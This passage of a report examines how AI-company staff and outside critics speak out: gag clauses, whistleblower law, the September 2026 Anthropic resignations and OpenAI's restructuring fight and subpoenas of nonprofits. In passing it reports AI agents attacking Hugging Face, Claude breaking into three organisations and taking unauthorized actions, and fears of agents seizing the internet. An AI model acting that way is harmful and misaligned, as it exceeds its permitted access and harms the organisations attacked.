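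The sequence applies to confidential information about risks. A company would set up an anonymous process for current and former staff to reach its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Staff would use that process before going public, and the company would not retaliate against those who published the information after the process failed. If no adequate process existed, they would remain free to go to the public directly.

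The letter's last principle resembles coordinated disclosure in software security but lacks the deadline. The letter did not define when the reporting process had failed, so a company could acknowledge a report, promise a review and keep reviewing for a year while the employee guessed whether that counted as failure. A fixed period would have protected both sides better, since both would know how long the company had before the employee could safely publish. The company could also fairly object to the principle as written, because a worried employee can be wrong and publication can't be undone.

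OpenAI replied that it valued debate and already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee led by board members. But both were internal, and the signatories wanted a route that also reached people outside the company.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was one of the signatories, and explained at the time that signing did not reflect any particular complaint about an employer. Nanda later argued against public statements by developers' researchers. That view is compatible with signing, because someone can think speaking out is usually a poor tactic and still want people who disagree to be free to try it.

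Nanda had previously worked at Anthropic. At the end of June, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements that people could not mention. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied on the forum within days that the company had never tied such terms to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had been removing the terms since 1 June, that people who had signed were free to say so, and that the company would not enforce the terms against anyone raising safety concerns.

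Nanda, who had signed one of these agreements, asked whether this meant that Anthropic would still enforce it against other criticism. The company then released Nanda from the whole clause. The question was a good one, because somebody has to decide what an exception for safety covers. Kirsch and Liguori criticised the same contract, but the exception would probably cover Kirsch's complaint that current models are not robust enough for classified military use and might not cover Liguori's objection to helping governments wage war.

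Anthropic had begun its review before Habryka's post, so publicity about its own agreements can't have prompted it. OpenAI had just had a week of bad press, which may have prompted the review instead. If so, former OpenAI staff improved the terms at a rival company without addressing that company.

### Why an unenforceable clause still works

One of the Google employees who spoke to The Washington Post doubted that a court would uphold the lifetime ban. "If it's not enforceable then the reason is to basically intimidate people," the employee said. The company may have had a more ordinary reason, such as using a template that nobody had reread for years, but the clause would frighten people either way.

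Suppose a former engineer thinks there is a 3% chance that the company would sue over a critical interview, and that defending the case would cost £150,000 in legal fees and lost work. The expected cost is £4,500, and the interview pays nothing. English courts usually order the loser to pay much of the winner's costs, but the engineer would have to find the money first and couldn't be sure of winning. Many people who could bear to lose £4,500 could not risk losing £150,000. If 200 former engineers reason this way, the company silences them all without filing a claim, and no judge has the chance to rule that the clause is void.

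Liguori described the same asymmetry to Breese. She had always been prepared to lose her job over her activism, she said, but the risk of "being sued by Google is different". An employee sued by one of the world's most valuable companies could lose more than a job, and can't easily say in advance how much more.

The best evidence on this comes from a different kind of contract, the non-compete clause, which forbids employees to join a rival. Starr, Prescott and Bishara surveyed about 11,500 American workers for *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020). Workers with non-competes moved to competitors less often, even in states whose courts refuse to enforce the clauses. Many in those states said the clause was an important reason they had declined a competitor's offer. Workers who thought their employer was likely to sue were more likely to have declined such an offer.

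These are correlations from a survey, and refusing a job isn't the same as withholding criticism. The effect on criticism could even be larger, because a new job comes with a salary and criticism doesn't. The finding about beliefs also suggests that Google's promise of 30 October helped. If people stay silent because they expect a lawsuit, a credible statement that none will come should make some of them willing to speak, even if the contract doesn't change.

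But staff would have to trust a promise that one executive made internally. English courts can hold a company to a clear promise that people have relied on, but the company can sometimes withdraw it after giving reasonable notice. An engineer planning to speak in 2030 would reasonably want a firmer guarantee, which a two-line amendment to the contract would provide. Google has not publicly explained why existing staff's contracts should keep a clause that it no longer wants to use against them.

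Kokotajlo, Kirsch and Liguori all took the risk of speaking before they had any assurance. But they are the people the clauses failed to silence, so their cases are little evidence of how many others stayed silent.

### What the law protects

In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any agreement between a worker and an employer to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. IBTimes UK explains that the worker must reasonably believe that the information is in the public interest and tends to show a specified kind of failure, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety. Google's clause therefore could not lawfully have stopped a DeepMind engineer from making a qualifying report. The missing exemption that Kirsch complained about mattered mainly because someone reading the clause without a lawyer would not know this.

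The protection covers information much better than opinion. Liguori told the BBC that Google's military work made her "ashamed to work at Google". A tribunal might well find that this sentence discloses no facts about a failure, in which case section 43J would not protect it. The law can therefore be more useful to someone who reveals a dangerous secret than to someone who criticises a public contract, even though the criticism does the company less harm.

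British law also sets extra conditions for disclosures to the press. The worker must reasonably believe the information is substantially true, not act for personal gain, and behave reasonably in the circumstances. Except in exceptionally serious cases, the worker must also have already raised the matter with the employer or a regulator, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. Kirsch's September disclosure may therefore have been valuable even though it had no visible effect on Google, because someone who first raises a matter privately is in a stronger legal position if they later publish the same information.

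California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids AI developers to use a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern through it. But the act protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers their reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, and doesn't mention journalists. Legislators considered protecting contractors and unpaid advisers too, but dropped them from the final text.

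SB 53 would probably not cover an engineer like Liguori, who worked on electricity grids, even in California. It would probably not cover most of what she wanted to say either, since the act defines catastrophic risk by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident involving particular kinds of AI failure or misuse. Other California law protects employees more generally when they report illegal conduct to the government.

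The European Union has the broadest rules. Its whistleblower directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including former employees, job applicants, freelancers and contractors' staff, and no contract can waive that protection. Since August 2026 the directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, and the European Commission's AI Office runs a confidential channel for reports. People can go public if they report to an authority and get no appropriate response within a set period, usually three months, a deadline that the Right to Warn letter lacked. They can do so sooner if the danger is imminent, or if they have reason to expect retaliation or collusion. The directive's main limit is that it covers only breaches, and a developer can do something many people consider reckless without breaking the AI Act.

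The United States has no equivalent federal law specifically for AI companies. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report serious security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law or dangers to public safety from AI. They could complain to the Department of Labor and later go to court, and an employer could not make them sign those rights away. This bill too is aimed at reports to officials and to people inside the company, and would do little for someone who wants to give an interview.

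Whistleblowers have already made some use of existing securities law. They complained privately to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements, and the complaint became public in July 2024 after someone gave it to The Washington Post. They alleged that the agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to waive their right to the rewards that the SEC pays to informants. An SEC rule forbids companies from obstructing people who want to report possible securities violations to it. OpenAI answered that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures, and pointed out that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

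Former staff can also take their objections to court, where a filing is usually public and a judge has to read it. In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, Steven Adler and Richard Ngo, asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. They argued that removing the nonprofit's control would betray the mission they had joined for. Because they weren't suing, they avoided most of the cost of litigation, but they also couldn't demand documents or decide when the case ended. A critic who sues gains those powers, but companies settle many such cases on confidential terms, which can again bar the critic from speaking.

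Outside researchers have much less protection than any of these people. An evaluator working under contract in Europe may be protected as someone who learned of a breach through work, but SB 53 does not protect the same evaluator in California, because they are not the developer's employee. Few independent researchers have signed a non-disparagement clause, so most are free to criticise the company, but if it closes their accounts in response, whistleblower law will rarely help them regain access.

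## The September 2026 resignations from Anthropic

Anthropic began removing non-disparagement terms from its agreements in 2024. In September 2026 two researchers who had just left the company, Jacob Coxon and Joe Benton, publicly criticised the whole industry within three days of each other. The day after Benton's post, Dario Amodei called on AI developers to slow down. Much of what followed was already under way before the resignations, so it cannot all be credited to them.

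### What Coxon and Benton said

Coxon, a 27-year-old from Britain, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He announced his resignation on X on 8 September, writing that neither company was "acting responsibly". Nolan (2026) covered the post in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Coxon thought that OpenAI's staff did not understand how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff did but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

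Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon was not accusing Anthropic of faking its safety work. Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that companies under pressure to race eventually have to cut corners. His complaint revealed no secrets and alleged no lawbreaking, so most whistleblower laws would have done little to protect him.

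Coxon was more hopeful in the rest of the thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed in Turkish. He thought warnings such as the Hugging Face attack had made it more feasible for American developers to agree on a slower pace, but he was less confident about avoiding a global race. He also urged researchers at the companies to use the moment to demand different conditions.

Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months, and employees' stock began vesting after six. His first shares would have vested in early November, shortly before the company went public. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Coxon gave up pay he would have earned by staying two more months, whereas Kokotajlo had been prepared to lose pay he had already earned at OpenAI. Coxon still had equity in OpenAI, one of the companies he was criticising, though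 it is hard to see how attacking OpenAI would have served that financial interest.

Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before he published *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* on 11 September (Benton, 2026). He explained that he had meant to write about the decision at some point, and that Coxon's resignation made him want to say more now. He argued that competition leads every developer to underinvest in safety. He thought a managed pace of development was technically achievable but lacked political will and legal protection, since companies that agreed to restrain themselves together could face antitrust claims.

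Benton doubted that there would be enough political will while outsiders couldn't see what was happening inside the companies. He wrote that a developer could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He was joining METR to show that independent checks are possible. He also wanted the public to demand stricter reporting of incidents and near-misses, and outside assessments of whether companies meet minimum safety standards.

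Coxon left the industry altogether, so no developer can threaten to withhold anything he needs for his work. Benton joined METR, which can see inside developers only with their consent and has admitted that it contests only some redactions. He may learn far more there than Coxon will from outside, but he may also find it harder to write another essay like this one.

### What executives say in private

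Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* quoted the passage, which named nobody. If Coxon was right, politicians who judge the danger by companies' public statements will underestimate how worried these executives and researchers are. Soares had made a similar argument about researchers' silence.

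Some of Coxon's former colleagues supported him under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, that is, for making an AI much smarter than people act as they intend. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reported that he also considered the risk from present models low. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called the current pace "frankly terrifying".

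This doesn't prove that executives are more alarmed in private, because outsiders can't compare their private and public remarks. The executives had also publicly acknowledged the basic danger. Benton pointed out that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The difference may lie more in tone and detail. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, Amodei (2026) wrote that the right choices could make AI's risks "very small". This is compatible with Hubinger's statement that the company had no plan yet for superintelligence, but an investor who read only Amodei would be much less worried.

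### Audience, polls and politicians

Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the time Axios published its interview on 9 September. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, so the number of people who read the thread will have been much lower. The BBC, CBS and the Guardian covered the story, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). A week after the post, *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter, described a surge in public attention to AI risk, which the chief executives' calls for a slowdown had increased further.

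A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September found that 69% of Americans had followed the news of companies calling for a slowdown, and 55% thought slowing down would be good. That is a large audience for a dispute about AI development, but the question was about the companies' statements, not Coxon's. Opinions of AI itself changed little. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if August's was about the same size, random sampling alone could produce a difference of nearly four points.

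Other polls are even harder to use as a before-and-after comparison. In October 2025, 53% of Americans told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. A Politico poll taken on 13–15 September 2026 found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of this, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). But someone can see a moderate risk without thinking the outcome likely, so the extra ten points may come from the wording. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 among liberals, and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. A three-year trend is little evidence of what changed in one week in September, and many of the people who heard Coxon's warning already agreed with it.

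Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence the week before Coxon resigned. A poll showing 68% support among likely voters came out the day after his post, so the post had almost no time to influence the answers. Senator Chris Van Hollen responded later, calling for the country to "pump the brakes" until it had mandatory safeguards and a testing regime, as Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported on 16 September.

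The House of Representatives was in recess until November, and President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Later that month he signed the White House accord with AI executives, but it was voluntary and left the pace of development to the companies.

### Whether the resignations led to the call for a slowdown

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of AI development, neither of which was a resignation. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents with greater abilities could take over the entire internet.

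Sam Altman agreed the same day, writing that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). If so, those discussions had probably begun before Coxon posted. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reported that Demis Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

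Blaze Media wrote that the employees' warnings had prompted Amodei's essay, but offered no evidence beyond the timing. Earlier events make this doubtful. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic had already argued in June that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause AI development. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and on 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations.

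In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading developers signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which called for tools that would allow a deliberate slowdown in automated AI development. The letter argued that society might need the option to buy time for safeguards and oversight, and that competition strongly discouraged companies from slowing down alone. Amodei signed, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*. Fortune (2026) reported that about a week before Coxon resigned, Anthropic wrote that it would "say more in the coming weeks" about how it would contribute to that effort. Anthropic was therefore already planning some kind of statement before the resignation.

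Coxon may still have affected the essay's date, its tone or how much it promised. A draft from before 8 September would help settle this, particularly if it already contained the commitment to embedded evaluators. The summer's hacks may have prompted both the resignation and the essay, which would explain why they came close together even if neither influenced the other. Coxon told Axios that the incidents had made the danger evident, and Amodei cited the worst of them as a reason for his proposal.

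Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, suggested a more modest effect, which was that Coxon had helped bring safety concerns into the mainstream, so Amodei could expect a better reception. This fits the dates and doesn't require Coxon to have changed Amodei's mind. Only Benton plainly said that Coxon's resignation had influenced him, and it influenced when he spoke, not his decision to leave.

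### Why earlier departures drew less response

Jan Leike had much more authority than Coxon when he left OpenAI in May 2024. He helped lead its Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much smarter than humans. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) mentioned that two key members of that team had quit, saying OpenAI emphasised financial gain over minimising the dangers. The article was mainly about Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team and left the company in February 2026. Neither Leike's nor Sharma's departure led to a public argument like the one in September.

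Sharma's warning was less direct than Coxon's. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* quotes a passage in which Sharma described constant pressure to "set aside what matters most" and found the same difficulty in himself and in society at large. A reader could agree with all of it and still not know what Anthropic should do differently. Coxon's accusation that two named companies were gambling with people's lives was much easier to repeat and to argue about.

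Another difference, which Nolan emphasised, was that current Anthropic employees publicly confirmed part of what Coxon said. A company can describe someone who quits as disgruntled or out of touch, but it can't easily say that about its own head of alignment science. Neel Nanda had predicted that public statements by developers' researchers would either go unnoticed or annoy their colleagues. People did notice Hubinger's and Marks's posts, although these had the advantage of following a post that millions had already seen.

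By September 2026 the public had also heard about AI agents breaking into real companies over the summer, whereas Leike's warning in 2024 had no comparable example. Anthropic had largely avoided such rebukes before, and it was preparing for one of the largest share offerings ever, so a dispute there was bigger news. It is impossible to say how much each of these differences contributed, because they all occurred together. Other critics can make a clear accusation and ask serving staff to support it, but they can't control whether hacking incidents have recently been in the news.

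A smaller audience doesn't always mean less influence. Leike's departure added to the scrutiny OpenAI was under when it released former staff from their non-disparagement terms. That concession was easy to make, since the company could do it in days by sending former employees a letter. Coxon wanted a coordinated slowdown, which no company could grant alone.

### Warnings as marketing

Some sceptics saw the autumn's warnings as publicity for the share offering, because calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which appeals to investors. Alberto mentioned this reading of Amodei's essay and the suspicion that Coxon's resignation was part of an orchestrated campaign. Anthropic's talk of a pause in June had drawn similar complaints. According to The Executive Brief, the technology journalist Tae Kim called it "FUD", short for fear, uncertainty and doubt.

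Coxon anticipated the charge and wrote that the fear was "not a marketing stunt". He gave up his Anthropic equity, so it is hard to believe that he was trying to raise the company's value. Benton defended Hubinger, who had started working on these problems almost a decade earlier, long before anyone got rich from language models. The risk estimates aren't new either. Nolan cited a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question specified losing control of it.

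These replies answer the charge of insincerity fairly well, but a company can still benefit from a warning that its employees sincerely believe. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a rule that keeps all developers in their current positions benefits whoever is ahead. China's Global Times complained that his proposal would preserve American dominance. On the other hand, having the person in charge of alignment say "we do not yet have a plan" would be an odd way to promote a company, especially one that markets itself as careful.

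What Anthropic gives up is more informative than guesses about its motives. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that the company's shares closed 15.9% higher on 30 November, the day Amodei announced a delay to the next model. A single day's price has many causes, but the rise gives no sign that investors thought the delay would seriously hurt the company.

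### What the companies did

Both companies took steps to slow down or tighten security before and after the resignations.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| By 1 September | Anthropic paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | Unauthorised actions by Claude |
| 12 September | Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators employee-like access | Making commitments on pace verifiable |
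| 28 September | OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | Safety concerns from its researchers |
| 30 November | Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks to pretraining its next model | A higher standard of safety |

The measures of 1 September can't have been a response to Coxon, who was still at the company then. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that they included assigning pretraining researchers, Coxon's group, to work on safeguards and security. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra followed concerns from its own staff, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The public argument may have made those staff more willing to object, or their managers more willing to listen, but OpenAI's stated reason suggests internal pressure.

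Kommersant's *Politico* reported in mid-September that Altman also gave safety as the reason OpenAI would not go public in 2026. But Nolan had already noted on 9 September that the timetable had slipped towards the following year. OpenAI may have had several reasons for the decision, and safety was the most flattering one to mention.

Amodei's November measures are better evidence of a change in conduct because they delayed valuable work. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January and paused the general release of new advanced models. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using newly trained AI to research future models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported. Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He denied that any particular incident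 had prompted it.

In the twelve weeks between Coxon's post and these measures, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The day before Anthropic's share offering, the Center for AI Safety also led a public statement on the risks the company was taking, which more than 1,000 people have since signed, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The offering went ahead the next day and raised more than $81 billion. Anthropic also continued to release updated models during the autumn.

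Amodei still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objected that Anthropic's idea of good practice remained "woefully inadequate", and that racing to superintelligence while setting an example encourages rivals to race too. Coxon had made much the same complaint when he resigned. Amodei promised to extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety by January. An extension while competitors continued training would be a far greater sacrifice for Anthropic than the first six weeks, and would be much harder to explain as marketing.

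## Advocacy groups and OpenAI: campaigns, subpoenas and a joint ballot measure

Coxon and Benton could warn the public, but neither could stop a company from acting. The advocacy groups that opposed OpenAI in 2025 came closer to that power. Opponents of the company's restructuring plan wrote to two state attorneys general who could challenge it. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online, could ask California's voters to regulate chatbots. OpenAI served subpoenas on several of the groups that criticised its restructuring, but it later sponsored a ballot measure with Common Sense Media.

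### The restructuring plan and its opponents

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. Four years later it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors. The nonprofit kept control and owned any profits above a fixed cap. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against the interests of shareholders. The new company would run the business, and the nonprofit would own some of the company's shares and do charitable work in health care, education and science.

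OpenAI gave commercial reasons for changing its structure in a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025). It said many potential investors had stayed away because it could not offer them ordinary shares, and those who did invest had made a prompt change of structure a condition. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI that year and Google $75 billion, and OpenAI feared that companies with no charitable purpose would overtake it.

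The opposition came together in April 2025. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta on the 9th. Two days later, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig asked a federal court to accept the twelve former employees' brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). Later that month, more than 30 experts, including nine former OpenAI employees and Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter under the name Not For Private Gain, addressed to Bonta and to Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated. According to Fortune, they also sent it to the nonprofit's board.

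Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) starts from OpenAI's legal purpose of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI uses AGI to mean highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The signatories argued that building AGI is only one way of serving that purpose, and that no sum of money would serve it better than control of a leading AI company. They added that the nonprofit's directors owe a duty to the public, and that an attorney general can sue them for neglecting it. At an ordinary public benefit corporation, only shareholders can sue, and they usually want more profit.

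Much of the letter consists of OpenAI's own words, such as Sam Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress, which listed nonprofit control and the profit cap as safeguards. The argument did not depend on any access that OpenAI could withdraw.

The judge refused to accept the former employees' court brief because it made factual claims and did not help with the legal questions then before the court. She had accepted an earlier brief from Encode, a small AI policy nonprofit. But OpenAI quoted the former employees' brief in its letter to Bonta, using their description of nonprofit control as a "fundamental safeguard" as evidence that the 2019 structure had protected the mission.

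Ten days before it wrote that letter, on 5 May, OpenAI had changed its plan and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. A week after the announcement, Not For Private Gain (2025) told the attorneys general that this might be a step in the right direction, but that OpenAI had to provide more detail.

### How the terms changed

| | Plan of December 2024 | Plan of May 2025 | Terms of October 2025 |
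|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the company | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints and removes directors; must consent to a sale or a new mission | Appoints and removes directors; can halt the release of a model |
| Directors' duty | At best, balance the mission against shareholders' interests | Balance the two | Mission alone on safety and security; balance on the rest |
| Cap on investors' profits | Not mentioned | Removed | Removed |
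| Nonprofit's stake | About $30 billion, according to press reports | "Large", with no figure | About $130 billion, or 26%, with a chance of more |

The May plan restored the nonprofit's power to choose the company's directors, but those directors could still have weighed a dangerous release against the money it would bring in. The October terms forbid that. Under the conditions listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit keeps its Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board.

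The new company also had to adopt the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) welcomed this, but pointed out that the promise is not legally binding because it is missing from the company's certificate of incorporation.

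There were larger gaps too. With one exception, the same people sat on both boards in October, so if the nonprofit's directors used their power to dismiss the company's directors, they would mostly be removing themselves from the company's board. Shareholders with two-thirds of the votes can also remove directors, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit lost its claim to profits above the cap and its right to govern AGI. In exchange it got a bigger stake and a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The critics worried that the warrant would reward the nonprofit for favouring speed.

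They called the outcome a substantial improvement on the plan of December 2024 but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Whether it was an improvement depends on the starting point. Compared with the structure OpenAI had before, the nonprofit gave up day-to-day control of the business and kept a veto over safety. If OpenAI expected to bargain and asked for more than it needed, some of what the critics won back was never at risk.

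### Who deserves the credit

The attorneys general have the strongest claim to credit. Jennings opened a review on 9 October 2024, six months before the open letters, and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. Her office attributed the May 2025 change to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta, and Jennings described a "long and intensive negotiation" over the final terms. OpenAI credited conversations with civic leaders and talks with both offices. Both accounts may be self-interested, since elected officials benefit from taking credit and OpenAI still needed the two offices not to object. Not For Private Gain had good reason to claim the victory for itself, but it also wrote that the attorneys general had extracted the 20 concessions in the final agreements.

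The critics' contribution is harder to determine. Jennings began her review in response to news of the plan, so publicity mattered from the start, but the open letters had not yet been written. Of the six safeguards listed in the April letter, OpenAI kept two more or less whole (a majority of independent directors and the Charter) and two in part (the priority of the mission and the attorneys general's power to enforce it). It dropped the profit cap and the nonprofit's ownership of AGI. One would expect this overlap if the letter had influenced the negotiators, but the signatories had taken the safeguards from OpenAI's public statements, where any competent state lawyer would have found them. A list of what the two offices were asking for in March 2025 would settle much of the question.

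Musk put pressure on OpenAI by suing it and offering to buy it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to block the restructuring while the case went on, because whether a charitable trust existed "remains a toss-up", Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported. A jury later threw the lawsuit out, according to PBS. But in the spring of 2025 OpenAI could not have known it would win, and such uncertainty over a company's ownership is alarming for its investors. Keeping the nonprofit in control addressed part of Musk's complaint.

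Musk's $97.4 billion offer in February 2025 may have given OpenAI's management its own reasons for one of the most visible concessions. That month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering new powers for the nonprofit in order to fend off a hostile takeover. Not For Private Gain acknowledged in a footnote that these included the power to appoint and remove directors.

The offer may also have made it harder to compensate the nonprofit cheaply. OpenAI's growth explains only part of the rise in the nonprofit's stake from $30 billion to $130 billion. The $30 billion was between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used. At October's valuation of about $500 billion, the same share would have been worth between $45 billion and $95 billion. The rest of the rise came from an increase in the nonprofit's share. A rival's public bid, Jennings's financial adviser and critics'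 complaints about an underpaid charity all added pressure to increase it.

Fortune (2025) described the May announcement as an attempt to relieve pressure from regulators, safety advocates, competitors and Musk. Because OpenAI answered them all with one change, nobody outside the company can tell which of them mattered most. The October terms are easier to attribute because they are detailed conditions that the two offices wrote into agreements with OpenAI, and no other opponent was in a position to demand them.

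### The subpoenas

OpenAI had long suspected that its rivals were behind some of its critics. In a May letter to Bonta, it wrote that the petitioners' legal positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors who stand to gain from its downfall". In August it sought evidence by subpoena, a legal demand for documents. According to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025), a sheriff's deputy served one on Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, at his home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner, and OpenAI also served Encode, which then had three full-time employees. NBC News counted at least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI and received subpoenas, according to Landymore, in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*.

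OpenAI issued the demands as part of its defence against Musk. Encode's brief had supported some of Musk's arguments, so asking whether he had paid for it was reasonable enough. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later published the nine requests sent to Encode, which Zvi's *OpenAI #15* reprinted. Six concerned Musk, people or organisations that OpenAI linked to him, or bids for OpenAI. The other three had no such limit and covered the names of all Encode's funders with amounts and dates, all its documents about OpenAI's governance, and all its documents about SB 53, the California law on AI transparency that Encode was then helping to pass.

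The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had organised an open letter about the restructuring, received similar demands, as did its founder, Tyler Johnston, at home in Oklahoma. Johnston said neither he nor the group had been involved in Musk's case. By his account, OpenAI was in effect asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation and former employee the group had spoken to about the restructuring. The inclusion of former employees is the most worrying, because someone who has left OpenAI and talks to a watchdog in confidence might well stop if the company could obtain the conversation.

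Kwon replied that subpoenas are routine when an outside group joins a lawsuit, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. He said that requests for "all" documents are standard, and that the lawyers on each side then narrow them down. He also said that deputies often work part-time delivering legal papers, and that this one had called Calvin beforehand. The Decoder reported that Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, complained that the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" when asked who funds them.

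Both groups deny the connection. Calvin said that Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to it. Kwon had described The Midas Project as "suddenly newly formed" after Musk sued. Johnston answered that the group was 19 months old and had once called OpenAI "saintly in comparison" with Musk's own AI company. Goldman noted that OpenAI had offered little evidence for its theory.

Kwon is right that lawyers often begin with broad requests, which explains why OpenAI asked for "all" documents about SB 53. It doesn't explain very well why a lawsuit over OpenAI's founding promises required documents about a state transparency bill at all. Kwon answered that Encode had publicly linked itself to both causes and OpenAI wanted to know who was paying for them. The request about funders would have covered that without the one about SB 53. Encode's subpoena also asked about Musk's bid and any role Meta had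 played in it. In late August a magistrate judge ruled that OpenAI would have to wait to obtain further evidence on both subjects, according to Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*.

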